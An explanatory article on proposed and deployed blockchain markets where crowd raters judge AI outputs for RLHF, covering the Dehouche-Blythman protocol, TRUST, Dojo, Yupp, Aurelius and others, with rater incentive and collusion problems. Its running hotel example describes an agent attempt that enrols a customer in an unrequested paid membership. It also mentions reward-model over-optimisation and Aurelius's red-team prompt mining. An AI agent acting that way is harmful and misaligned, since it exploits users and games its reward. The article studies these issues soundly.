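# Crowdsourced human ratings on blockchains as feedback for training AI agents

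## What is being proposed?

AI companies train their systems partly on human judgement. People compare two of a system's outputs and pick the better one, and the company adjusts the system to produce more of what people picked. Companies mostly buy these judgements from specialist vendors. Several projects and research papers propose an open market instead, where people sign up as raters to judge an AI system's output or behaviour. A program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep, collects their answers and pays for them. Some of the work they judge comes from agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by using software tools or acting on websites and accounts.

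### One rating, from posting to payment

Suppose a developer is training an agent to handle travel bookings and gives it the same task twice, cancelling a hotel room. The developer saves the trajectory of each attempt, which is the full record of what the agent saw and did. In attempt A, the agent reads the cancellation terms and cancels before the deadline. In attempt B, it also cancels in time, but it ticks a box that signs the customer up for a paid membership. Checking only whether the room was cancelled would not distinguish the two attempts, but a person reading both trajectories would see the difference.

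*A Blockchain Protocol for Human-in-the-Loop AI* (Dehouche and Blythman, 2022) describes a way for developers to buy human judgements. To have raters choose between two agent trajectories, a developer sends a message to a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that holds and pays out money by fixed rules. The message specifies the type of question (a choice), the number of alternatives (two) and how long the question stays open, and it includes a fee, say $6. The trajectories are kept in ordinary storage off the blockchain, where raters with the right credential can open them.

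Three raters compare the files, and each sends back a number, 0 for attempt A or 1 for attempt B. The contract records the number only if the sender holds the credential and has not already answered, the question is still open, and the number is 0 or 1. Once time is up, each rater requests payment and receives $2, an equal share of the fee. The developer then downloads the answers and combines them, for instance by majority vote, into one more comparison to train on.

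None of the four checks measures the quality of the judgement, so a rater who sent 0 without opening either file would pass all four and receive the same $2 as a careful rater.

Later designs keep this basic structure and add quality control. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotation market in which three to five people label each item and software looks for inconsistent answers. The system also mixes in questions with known answers, which raters cannot tell from the rest. It pays raters according to a quality score instead of splitting the payment equally.

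### From comparisons to a trained agent

The developer uses the answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a three-step process that trains a model to produce what human raters are predicted to prefer.

The developer first collects thousands of comparisons like the one between the two hotel cancellations. Raters often answer on a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and developers commonly reduce these answers to A or B before training. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the winning answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. Attempt A might still have beaten attempt B if the agent had cancelled the wrong night.

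Next the developer fits a reward model, a second model that learns from the ratings to predict how people would score a new output. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores the reward model gives the two attempts. If attempt A scores 2 and attempt B scores 1, exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that about 73 in 100 raters would choose A. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, and equal scores give 0.5. Fitting adjusts the model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The fitted model can then score trajectories that nobody has rated.

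The formula is a simplification even when every rater is honest. *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, lists problems with reducing preferences to one number: they drift while people are labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and have several dimensions. Considered choices and random clicks also carry the same weight in the fit unless the developer filters or weights them beforehand.

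In the last step the developer optimises the agent against the reward model. The agent attempts new tasks, the reward model scores each attempt, and a training algorithm shifts the agent towards behaviour that scores higher. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the quantity they maximise is

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

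where a larger β holds the agent closer to where it began. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for people, and an agent that chases its score too hard can end up with behaviour that scores well and pleases nobody.

A small number of ratings can have a large influence on a model. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe became the early template, Lambert gives about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final optimisation. In that final stage, the reward model scored each output instead of a person. The raters' mistakes reached the trained model through the reward model, so it matters who the raters were and what they had been paid to do. Training recipes now have many more stages, and human comparisons are one of several inputs.

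### What the blockchain contributes

The computers that keep a blockchain group new entries into blocks, and each block contains a hash of the block before it. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a piece of data. *Decentralized Crowdsourcing for Human Intelligence Tasks with Efficient On-Chain Cost* (Liang, Li and Shin, 2022) describes the two properties that make hashes useful: nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash, and nobody can rebuild a file from its hash. If someone changed an old entry, its block's hash would therefore no longer match the one stored in the next block, and the other computers would reject the altered copy.

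The main attraction of a blockchain for a ratings market is that no company has to hold the money. On an ordinary crowdwork platform, developers and raters both have to trust the company that runs it, and Liang and colleagues note that Amazon's Mechanical Turk charges a fee of up to 45% of what the requester pays workers. Without such a company, a developer could read the answers and then refuse to pay. A smart contract prevents the simplest form of this cheating by collecting the developer's payment before any answers come in.

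Bugs in a smart contract can't be fixed if its code can't be changed. In the code printed in Dehouche and Blythman's paper, the payout loop moves past a task only after paying for it, so once a rater has been paid for one task, their next payment request gets stuck on that same task and fails. Huang and colleagues plan to use contracts whose code the operators can replace, which would allow such bugs to be fixed but would also let the operators change the rules.

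Raters are usually paid in tokens, which are tradable units issued on a blockchain, and they also put down a deposit in tokens, called a stake. They get the stake back if they leave in good standing but can lose part or all of it for bad work, a penalty known as slashing. The stake is meant to give anonymous strangers something to lose. In the auditing system at the centre of *TRUST*, a larger stake also raises a rater's chance of selection and the weight of the rater's vote. If three raters have staked 60, 20 and 20 tokens, the first holds 60% of the vote.

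### An unaltered record and a true one

Very little of a rating can be stored on the blockchain. Every participating computer stores a copy of every entry, and at the prices Liang and colleagues used, storing one megabyte on Ethereum, a popular public blockchain, cost about $34,632. A trajectory with screenshots can easily be several megabytes, and it may contain a customer's name and card details, which should not be stored where anyone can read them.

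Designers therefore split the material between the chain and outside storage. Huang and colleagues put the encrypted content on the InterPlanetary File System, a storage network in which a file's address derives from its hash. They keep the address, the votes, the final verdicts and a list of who judged what on the chain. An earlier version, *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), uses the same split for reasoning traces that include an AI system's calls to outside tools. Because raters can copy votes they can see, many designs have raters lock in a hidden answer and disclose it later, a procedure known as commit-reveal.

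The hotel example would leave entries like these:

| Entry on the chain | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A payment of $2 to a rater's account | The money moved, and when | Whether the work deserved it |
| The hash of a trajectory file | A file that turns up later is the one the developer posted | Whether the file is a faithful log of what the agent did |
| A vote for attempt A | This account sent this answer before the deadline | Whether anyone opened the files first |
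| Three votes from three accounts | Three accounts answered | Whether three different people did |

The properties in the middle column are useful because they prevent a developer from quietly deleting votes that went against the agent, and let an outsider recount the votes years later. But they all concern the recorded entry, while the right-hand column concerns the world outside the record. *SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of blockchain-based AI, makes the same point about data in general: a record that nobody can alter helps auditors but does not by itself stop anyone from putting bad data into it.

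ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries in which accounts can leave feedback on AI agents, and its contracts have run on Ethereum since January 2026. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements from three blockchains in which more than 98% of the feedback records identify neither a payment nor a task that the feedback is about. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) attributes this to the standard's rules, which let any account except those of the agent's owner or operator submit a rating without proof of having used the agent. Some of these ratings may well be sincere, but the blockchain records give readers little evidence of which ones are.

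### Careless raters and coordinated raters

A market in ratings can pay people well for low-effort rating, which means rating work without examining it. Suppose that reading the two hotel trajectories properly takes ten minutes. At $2 a comparison, a careful rater earns $12 an hour, while one who clicks at random every five seconds earns at a rate of $1,440 an hour for as long as the tasks last. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, treat effort and truthfulness as separate choices and warn that a failure in either can seriously damage RLHF. This problem exists wherever people label data for money. In an open market, the developer also may not know who the raters are and has no employment relationship with them.

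Raters collude when they coordinate their answers to earn more or to push a particular result. For example, pupils who mark one another's homework might agree beforehand to give everyone full marks. The teacher then sees marks that all agree and look like independent opinions.

Fixing one of these two problems can worsen the other. One way to discourage random clicking is to pay only the raters who agree with the majority, and the auditing scheme in *TRUST* defines a correct vote as one that matches the consensus. But if two of the three hotel raters agree beforehand to always answer A, they form the majority every time and get paid without opening a file. The third rater, who reads everything, goes unpaid whenever B is the better attempt. Agreement is good evidence of care only if the raters reached it separately. Liang and colleagues assume that workers do not collude, and they rely on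 an outside authority that checks identities to detect one person working under two. Both are reasonable ways to make a proof tractable, but neither condition is guaranteed in an open market.

### Training and reputation

The three votes that the contract collects could serve as training feedback or as reputation. If the developer fits a reward model to them and optimises the agent against it, they are training feedback, and the agent's behaviour changes. Publishing them on a page where travellers choose a booking agent makes them reputation, which affects how much business the agent gets but not how it behaves. The ERC-8004 registries collect reputation.

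A developer cannot easily turn general ratings of an agent into training data after the fact. A reward model learns from judgements paired with the thing judged, so each rating must be linked to the trajectory the rater saw, and ideally to the alternative the rater turned down. An agent's score of 90 with no task attached may help a customer choose, but it gives a reward model almost nothing to learn from.

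Projects in this area often mix human scores with scores produced by software. In the *TRUST* auditing system, programs and language models handle all but 5–10% of the checks, because a language model's verdict costs between one and ten cents and a human expert's costs $1 to $10. Huang and colleagues also put the human error rate at about 30% and the language models' at about 5%, though the humans get the harder items. A developer might sensibly train on the cheaper verdicts, but the agent would then be learning from a language model's judgments, which reflect people's preferences only as far as that model has already learned them.

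## Who has proposed or built such markets?

Before today's AI agents existed, Microsoft researchers Harris and Waggoner (2019) proposed in *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain* that a smart contract should hold a machine-learning model that anyone could use and improve by contributing data. They suggested both money and game-like rewards for data that kept the model accurate on a test set, and they released a free implementation for Ethereum. Contributors supplied training examples but did not judge the model's outputs.

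Later projects ask people for judgements, and most pay them to label or compare outputs. A few ask for something else, such as a public statement of how AI should behave. Some projects that seem similar use software instead of people to make the judgements.

### Paid answers on Ethereum

Dehouche and Blythman posted their protocol on 20 November 2022, ten days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They call each question a "Human Intelligence Primitive". The hotel comparison in the previous section is an example of the simplest kind the protocol allows.

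Raters can give four types of answer. A choice picks one alternative, and a ranking puts all of them in order. Sorting places each alternative in one of several ordered classes, such as "safe", "doubtful" and "dangerous". Dehouche and Blythman suggest sorting for independent safety audits of AI systems. Classification uses unordered classes, such as "wrong date" and "wrong hotel". The type affects how much a developer learns from one answer. For example, a rater who ranks four trajectories implicitly compares all six pairs.

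In the published code, the contract's owner sets one fee for each type of question, and the contract rejects any other payment. A developer would therefore pay the same for a comparison of two hotel trajectories, which might take ten minutes, as for a choice between two company logos, and could not offer more to attract careful readers. The code also calculates each payment from the fee in force when the rater claims the money, so an owner who halved the fee after the answers came in would halve the raters' pay. Raters would have to trust the owner, even though avoiding a trusted middleman is a large part of the case for using a contract.

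Pay also depends on how many people answer. If twelve people had compared the hotel trajectories instead of three, each would have earned 50 cents. The equal split is meant to steer raters towards questions that few others have answered. But the developer cannot cap the number of answers, so an easy question could attract dozens of people who earn a few cents each. Each also pays the network's transaction fee when collecting the money.

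The code refers to a credential on Kovan, a test network where Ethereum developers tried out contracts with tokens that had no monetary value. Dehouche and Blythman planned experiments in Algovera, a community of data scientists that partly funded the work, but their paper reports no ratings.

### Dojo and the Bittensor network

Bittensor is a blockchain network divided into subnets. Each subnet runs a competition for one kind of digital work and pays in tokens. In one example from Bittensor's documentation, a subnet rewards the participants who return the best completions of a text prompt.

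A subnet's miners do its work. Its validators evaluate that work independently, as rya-sge explains in *Bittensor, decentralized production of artificial intelligence* (2024). The subnet's incentive mechanism defines what counts as useful work. According to a Bittensor guide, miners receive 41% of the rewards and validators receive another 41%. A participant among the three lowest performers in a subnet may be removed at the end of a scoring period and have to register again.

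These roles suit work that a validator can check, such as arithmetic. On a subnet for human ratings, miners supply people's opinions of an AI system's output, and a validator who disagrees with a rating does not know whether the rater was careless or just had a different view.

Dojo is a Bittensor subnet built by Tensorplex Labs. According to the company's description in *YZi Labs Invests in Tensorplex Labs* (Kumar, 2025), Dojo is meant to collect people's preferences and feedback, use them to improve AI models and agents, and reward the contributors. Tensorplex hopes that agents will eventually be able to call on people through Dojo in the middle of a task.

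The rewards on Dojo come from newly issued tokens. Learn Bittensor's directory page *Dojo* put the subnet's share of these at 1.01%. Kumar explains that an influential group of validators decided each subnet's share until an upgrade to Bittensor made the shares depend on the market value of each subnet's own token. An AI developer who finds Dojo's ratings useful therefore affects the subnet's rewards only indirectly, by changing what traders think its token is worth. Traders could also bid up the token of a subnet whose ratings nobody uses.

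Tensorplex Labs has published a dataset of about 12,500 rows of human feedback from Dojo on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Its name indicates that it is meant for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without first fitting a separate reward model. A row in such a dataset normally holds a prompt and one pair of answers. By comparison, the InstructGPT reward model used about 33,000 prompts. Tensorplex also offers a Dojo dataset twice as large, but labels it synthetic, which normally means that software wrote it.

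Vana, a network for pooling people's data, describes another project that brings human ratings to Bittensor, run by SocialTensor, the team behind Bittensor's subnet 23. The subnet's models generate text, people rate and rank it on a web page, and the ratings go back to the subnet's miners and validators. The stated aim is to track what readers find convincing, since people become harder to fool as they see more machine-written text. A system that learned from these ratings could become more useful or only better at passing for a person, depending on what the raters were asked to reward.

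### Companies that collect or sell ratings

Reppo runs what it calls a prediction market, where publishers post content and voters give feedback on it. In an ordinary prediction market, people stake money on an outcome and get paid if they were right. A preference has no outcome to wait for, so a market for preferences needs another way to settle who was right.

According to Reppo's *Subnets*, the Reppo Foundation currently pays the incentives on the public subnets, which are unrelated to Bittensor's. Companies and individuals can also open their own subnets to collect training data for language models, self-driving cars or robots. Reppo says it aims to publish open datasets that show its data to be "superior to those created by data vendors and sweat shops", but it offers no measurement of this yet. It also gathers evaluations for a public leaderboard of models, which uses ratings to establish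 reputation.

OORT sells human feedback to businesses. In *RLHF*, OORT claims more than 350,000 active members in 136 countries and says it verifies every feedback task and records it on a blockchain. It does not explain there how it verifies a task, which could mean having a second person check the judgement or only confirming that the task was completed. The blockchain, the Olympus Protocol, is OORT's own, so its records protect customers against changes by OORT only to the extent that other people run the computers that store them.

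In an undated essay, Sapien argues that sharing feedback work among people around the world would cut the cost of training and bring in a wider range of views. It also proposes using smart contracts to pay contributors according to how much their feedback improves the model.

Paying raters by how much they improve the model would reward the right thing, but one person's effect is very hard to measure. Suppose that 1,000 people each contribute 20 comparisons and the model's test score rises from 70 to 72. The average contributor accounts for 0.002 points. To find out whether a particular rater did better, the developer would have to retrain the model without that rater's comparisons, and two training runs on identical data can easily differ by more than 0.002 points. A developer could measure the effect of large groups of raters, but careless members of a good group would then share its reward.

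Sapien's evidence on cost is also weak. The essay cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a lean and decentralised approach, and says the company built a competitor to ChatGPT for $5.6 million. But DeepSeek is a single company that trained its own model, and the figure covers computing for a training run, so it is little help in judging what human feedback costs or how best to buy it.

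Going by the reported numbers, Yupp attracted more users than the other companies. It launched in June 2025 and showed people two or more answers to each question they asked, from a pool of over 500 AI models. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that users earned credits, exchangeable for cryptocurrency or cash, by rating the answers. This has an advantage over hiring people to rate answers to other people's questions, because users who want a good answer have some reason to read each one. But anyone who came only for the credits could ask questions they didn't care about and rate the answers at random.

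The investment firm a16z crypto backed Yupp. In *Investing in Yupp*, the firm called crypto a "trust machine" for evaluating AI and looked forward to helping the company build a feedback loop on a blockchain. Yupp planned to make money by selling preference data to AI companies. It raised $33 million and signed up 1.3 million users, according to Failory's *When judging AI became a job*, but closed in 2026, less than a year after its launch.

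TechCrunch's *Yupp.ai shuts down less than a year after launching* quotes the founders as saying that they had not found a strong enough fit between the product and its market, partly because AI models had improved so quickly. Failory likewise concludes that the market had moved elsewhere by early 2026. These accounts suggest that attracting raters is easier than finding customers for their ratings, though they don't show that Yupp's ratings were bad. A project that pays its raters from newly issued tokens or a foundation's budget can put off finding customers for a long time.

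### The annotation market in *TRUST*

The most detailed design for a labelling market comes from Huang and colleagues, who published it in April 2026. The market is part of a larger system for checking AI reasoning, which has three tiers of checkers: ordinary programs, language models and human experts. The labelling market uses the language models and human experts.

A developer who wants ratings first stakes tokens and specifies the task type, required quality, annotator tier and payment. The task then joins a shared pool, where human annotators claim tasks that match their expertise. Three to five annotators label each item by commit-reveal. The developer can ask for comparisons, scores on a scale, written reasoning, labels for harmful content or fact checks.

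Language models then check the labels, and the system flags items on which the annotators disagree. These results and the annotators' answers to planted questions, the hidden tests with known answers, feed into the quality score:

Q = w₁ × agreement + w₂ × planted questions + w₃ × consistency + w₄ × expertise

Agreement measures how often an annotator matches the others, consistency measures how closely their work follows their own past pattern, and expertise reflects their credentials. The score determines the annotator's pay, and an annotator with a low score can also lose part of their stake.

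Huang and colleagues do not fix the four weights, and a great deal depends on them. Suppose that a careful annotator often notices problems that the others miss, such as the unwanted membership in the hotel example, while a second annotator skims and picks whatever answer is usual. Give them these illustrative scores:

| | Agreement | Planted questions | Consistency | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
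| Careful annotator | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Skimming annotator | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the careful annotator scores 0.725 and the skimmer 0.80, so the skimmer earns more. If most of the weight moves to planted questions, with weights of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the careful annotator scores 0.86 and the skimmer 0.74. But someone has to write planted questions with known answers and keep them secret. The consistency term also rewards a person who has always clicked A without reading, because those answers are perfectly consistent.

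In the wider system, Huang and colleagues give 70% of fees to the checkers and divide the rest among a treasury, people who stake tokens and an insurance fund. Liang and colleagues reported that Mechanical Turk charged up to 45% on top of what workers receive, which leaves workers at least about 69% of the total. If the 70% split applied to annotation, raters would keep about the same share as workers do at Mechanical Turk's highest rate, although blockchain designs are supposed to improve on that platform.

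Huang and colleagues report experiments on other parts of the system but no trial of the annotation market. The labelling projects compare as follows:

| Project | Who pays the raters | What the blockchain is for | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehouche and Blythman | The developer, at a fixed fee | Questions, answers and payments | Test-network code, 2022 |
| Dojo | Bittensor, by issuing tokens | Rewards | Subnet with published data |
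| Reppo | A foundation, on public subnets | The market between publishers and voters | Public subnets, according to the company |
| OORT | Business customers | A record of each feedback task | Commercial service, according to the company |
| Sapien's proposal | Not specified | Payments | Argued for in an essay |
| Yupp | The company, which hoped to sell the data | Cryptocurrency payouts, with more planned | Closed in 2026 |
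| *TRUST* annotation market | The developer, who also stakes tokens | Hidden votes, quality certificates and payments | Design, 2026 |

### A public ledger of wishes

In one informal proposal, people would pay to post a written wish on a public ledger about how AI should behave, rather than earn tokens for rating outputs. Everyone would pay a small minimum fee, and anyone could destroy additional tokens to give their wish more influence. The text would be public, but the author could stay anonymous.

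Proponents worry about who decides how AI models should behave. A small group at an AI company writes the principles its models learn to follow, and a short document can only roughly express what even those people want. A ledger could record millions of specific views separately instead of averaging them into one text.

During training, the system would draw a sample of wishes for each response, and a language model would judge how well the response fits each one. The response's overall score would be an average weighted by the tokens destroyed:

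score = (b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + bₙsₙ) / (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)

Here sᵢ is the judge's score on wish i, between 0 and 1, and bᵢ is the value of the tokens that the wish's author destroyed. Suppose 1,000 travellers each destroy $1 to ask that agents never sign them up for anything unrequested, and a hotel group destroys $4,000 to ask that agents enrol customers in loyalty schemes. An agent that ticks the membership box scores 0 on the travellers' wishes and 1 on the hotel group's. Its overall score is 4,000/5,000, or 0.8, so training would reinforce behaviour that 1,000 of the 1,001 participants objected to.

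The case for the proposal depends on selfish wishes cancelling out. It represents each wish as an arrow with one part pointing towards the good of humanity and another towards the good of its author. When many wishes are added together, the shared part grows, while the selfish parts roughly cancel if they all point in different directions. This works when people each want an AI system to favour them personally, but fails when many wealthy participants want the same thing, as hotel chains might with loyalty schemes, because their selfish parts point the same way and add up.

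The proposer concedes that influence would depend on wealth and that rich participants would collude, but replies that the rich already influence AI less visibly, and that people could cheat a system based on verified identities by buying or borrowing other people's. The warning about identities is fair, but limiting each person to one wish would at least make the hotel group recruit 1,000 people. Nobody has built the ledger, and the proposer was unsure how to do so. Even if somebody did, people would not rate the agent's behaviour themselves, because a language model would judge it by interpreting what they had written.

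### A few human judgements, extended by competing models

People working on funding for Ethereum software piloted a method called distilled human judgment in 2025 to address the scarcity of careful judgment. The usual illustration is a teacher with 1,000 assignments who has time to mark only 100. Several AI models mark all 1,000, and the teacher uses the model that best matches her 100 marks. The models' builders don't know which assignments she marked, so their models have to do well on all of them.

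The main pilot, Deep Funding, divided money among roughly 4,300 open-source software projects that Ethereum relies on. Between 50 and 70 jurors compared some of the projects, judging which of two projects mattered more to a third and by how much. Competing models assigned weights to all the projects, and the organisers scored each model by how closely its weights matched the jurors' answers. A combination of the most accurate models then set the final weights. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, committed over $170,000 for the software projects, and the builders of the models competed for another $30,000.

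The winning models do much the same job as a reward model in RLHF, except that outsiders compete to build them and the organisers withhold the human answers to test them. A developer could apply the same method to agents by having experts judge 100 trajectories and letting competing models score thousands more.

The size of the human sample limits how reliably such a contest can pick the best model. If a model agrees with the experts on 80 of 100 hidden comparisons, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. A rival that gets 84 right may just have been lucky, and with dozens of entrants, the leader's score probably owes something to luck. The experts therefore need to give enough answers both to be representative and to separate the best models.

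Deep Funding tested the method as a way to divide money. It did not train an agent, and it paid the prize money to model builders instead of raters.

### Visions of cooperation and markets judged by software

*Incentivized Symbiosis* (Chaffer, Goldston and Gemach D.A.T.A. I, 2024) is far more general. It proposes a "social contract" between people and AI, with rules and rewards written into a blockchain. The third author is an AI trading agent. The paper borrows from contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how to reward someone so that serving your interests also serves theirs. An agent would receive more when its actions reflected goals that people had defined.

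Chaffer and colleagues present a conceptual framework and call for research into whether such incentives work. Their "reward" also differs from the one in RLHF because it consists of tokens sent to an agent's account. Unlike a reward model's score, which is used to train the model, these tokens do not change the model, and they influence its behaviour only if it already acts to acquire them. Most developers would probably be uneasy about an agent that acts to acquire tokens.

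Aurelius is closer to a working market. It runs on Bittensor and aims to produce data for aligning AI systems, that is, making them behave as people intend. Aurelius' *Protocol Architecture* describes its first design, in which miners searched for prompts that made a language model give unsafe, biased or deceptive answers. They scored the answers with automated tools, such as classifiers for abusive language, and submitted the prompts, answers and scores. Validators reran each prompt to check whether the failure recurred and whether the miner had used the tools correctly. A body called the Tribunate approved the tools, wrote the scoring rules and controlled the rewards.

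In this design, people could invent prompts or set rules, but software scored the answers. Aurelius said only that the Tribunate might draw on human experts over time. The data would have been useful for finding where a model fails rather than for recording what people prefer.

When Aurelius announced the design on a forum for AI safety research, one commenter doubted that competition would be enough. The commenter argued that attackers good enough at breaking models might also be able to mislead the people who supply the corrections and drain their stakes, in which case the project "just moves from the ai alignment problem to the aurelius alignment problem". The team replied that miners and validators were not playing against each other and that validators would reward whatever the protocol defined as valuable. It then asked readers how to define "valuable", although the objection was largely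 about who would choose that definition and how well they would choose it.

Aurelius, by then operating as Bittensor's subnet 37, changed its product in a later whitepaper. Participants now compete to build simulated worlds in which many AI agents interact and live with the consequences of their actions, and records of these interactions become training data. Aurelius hopes that agents in a suitable world will learn that considering others is the best long-term strategy, much as cooperation evolved in animals. People now design the worlds and the scoring instead of looking for particular failures, so human judgement is even further removed from the individual data points. Aurelius claims in the whitepaper that the approach could in principle align models of any capability, and in the accompanying post it asks researchers how to test whether the data works.

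### Has any market's data trained a better model?

AI developers mainly need to know whether a model trained on ratings from one of these markets would be at least as good as one trained on ratings bought in the usual way. None of the works named in this section reports such a comparison. Tensorplex Labs has published ratings, Reppo has said it intends to show that its data is better, and OORT advertises accuracy. *TRUST* and the Ethereum protocol are designs. Companies may have run private tests, but customers can't rely on unpublished results.

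A researcher could run a simple, fair test by paying a conventional vendor's raters to judge the same prompts and pairs of answers as in Dojo's human-feedback dataset. The researcher would then train two copies of the same model, one on each set of ratings, and have a third group of people compare the two models' answers without knowing which was which. Keeping the model and the pairs the same would isolate the effect of who did the rating. If the pairs differed, a market with better prompts could seem to have better raters.

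Detecting a smaller difference takes more final comparisons. If people prefer the market-trained model 55% of the time, about 400 independent comparisons are enough for a 95% confidence interval to exclude an even split. A 52% preference would take about 2,400. At $2 each, those would cost $4,800, and Yupp raised several thousand times that amount. Training and the vendor's ratings would cost extra.

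Such a test would still cover only single answers to prompts. To give feedback on agents, raters would have to judge whole trajectories, which take longer to read, so they would be more tempted to skim. Dojo's stated aims include improving agents, and the *TRUST* market accepts written judgements of reasoning, but neither project has reported an agent trained on the feedback collected.

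## How does this differ from RLHF as AI companies practise it?

RLHF is a method for training a model, while a rating market is a way to obtain the ratings. A developer could buy half its comparisons from a market and half from a vendor, then fit one reward model to all of them. Most of the schemes in the previous section therefore change who supplies the feedback and how those people get paid, but not the learning algorithm.

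None of the rating markets offers a new way of turning judgements into changes in a model, so the useful comparison is between how they and AI companies buy human judgement. Tensorplex Labs offers Dojo's ratings for DPO, which doesn't need a separate reward model, but AI companies use DPO too, and it works the same way on comparisons bought from a vendor. The public ledger of wishes would change more, because a language model would score the agent directly. Companies already do something similar in constitutional AI, where a language model judges outputs against a list of written principles, so the ledger would mainly change who writes the principles.

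### How companies buy human feedback

A developer who wants human comparisons usually hires a vendor. According to Lambert, the two agree on long written instructions covering corner cases and priorities, and the developer may have to book raters for mathematics or programming weeks ahead. In a typical small contract of about $500,000, ratings arrive in weekly batches over six weeks. The developer expects to discard more ratings from the early batches than from the later ones, and hopes to see the model improve by week four or five. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action.

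Raters see little of the RLHF process. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya. To work with Mercor, a company that sells training data, she signed a contract and agreed to a background check and monitoring software. Several hundred people on her project wrote questions that users might ask, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for a good answer. Other workers then reviewed the results. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client", so Katya never learned whose AI she was training. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and then cancelled it.

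Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor places tens of thousands of experts on part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that these experts work in secret under hefty non-disclosure agreements.

Pay varies widely. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a running count by the job board AITraining.jobs, put the median advertised rate at $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, with typical rates between $35 and $150. Recruiters advertise as much as $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Rates for similar work also differ between platforms. For law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists $300 an hour at one company and $24 at another. Some vendors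 pay by the task, which gives their raters the same reason to rush as raters in an open market. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a journalist who labelled data for Invisible Technologies said she earned more when she finished more tasks.

Companies also differ in how tightly they control the raters. Coyne (2026) contrasts two early projects in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and treated 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off for applicants. Anthropic's early project was close to an open market in this respect, because its researchers mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement, although they banned a few for very poor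 work.

| | Through a vendor | In an open market |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of raters | Interviews, tests and background checks | Anyone with an account, or with a credential if the design requires one |
| Instructions and training | Long guidelines; researchers or managers answer questions | A task description, often with nobody to ask |
| Payment | Ordinary money, by the hour or the task | Usually tokens, by the task or by a quality score |
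| Quality checks | Tests, review by other workers, discarded batches | Planted questions, agreement between raters, loss of stake |
| Who sees the data | The developer, the vendor and contracted raters | The developer and the raters, plus the public for anything on the chain |
| Disputes | Managers, then contract law | A vote or a fixed formula |
| Speed | Weeks to arrange, then weekly batches | Immediate, if suitable raters turn up |
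| Cost of a ten-minute comparison | About $8.33 in pay at $50 an hour, plus the vendor's margin | $2 in the hotel example, plus network fees and checks |

The gap in the last row comes mostly from the assumption about pay, since raters in the hotel example earn only $12 an hour. To attract the vendor's raters, a market would have to offer them close to the vendor's rates. It would save the vendor's margin but have to pay for its own checks. For instance, if one task in ten is a planted question, each useful comparison costs about 11% more.

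Speed is a better argument for an open market. Lambert stresses that comparisons work best when they use outputs from the model in training or a closely related one, so they become less useful as the model changes. In a market that never closes, raters could start rating a new version of the travel agent the day it was ready.

New raters take time to learn what a developer wants, and their contact with the developer matters. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) followed two groups who wrote conversations for a chatbot that answers from retrieved documents. In-house workers could ask questions and get immediate, personal replies. External workers got their instructions through an intermediary, who received the researchers' comments in batches and chose how to pass them on. Raters in an open market would have even less contact with the developer,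 and if different people took part each week, the developer would have to keep teaching beginners.

Both arrangements have several people judge each item. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), a study of reward models, had three contracted annotators label each sample and settled disagreements by review and fixed rules. The *TRUST* market adds a financial penalty.

### Machines now do much of the judging

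AI companies have partly moved away from the human ratings that these markets sell. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the public documentation of six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Early projects collected 50,000 to 200,000 human comparisons and some later ones used millions, but models now generate most of the training data in the projects that disclose the mix. In their 2025 documents for Claude 4 and GPT-5, Anthropic and OpenAI do not mention whether or how they used human-collected data.

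Despite that silence, Mercor's contracts suggest that people are still part of the process. Lambert says that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models. Coyne notes that AI judges cost much less than people and that, in initial studies, models trained on their verdicts did about as well on benchmarks or better.

The work that companies buy from people has also changed. According to 凤凰网, chatbots trained on ratings became good at sounding clever but stayed unreliable, except in programming, where a computer can check automatically whether code runs. Companies have since paid professionals billions of dollars to write criteria for fields that have no such test.

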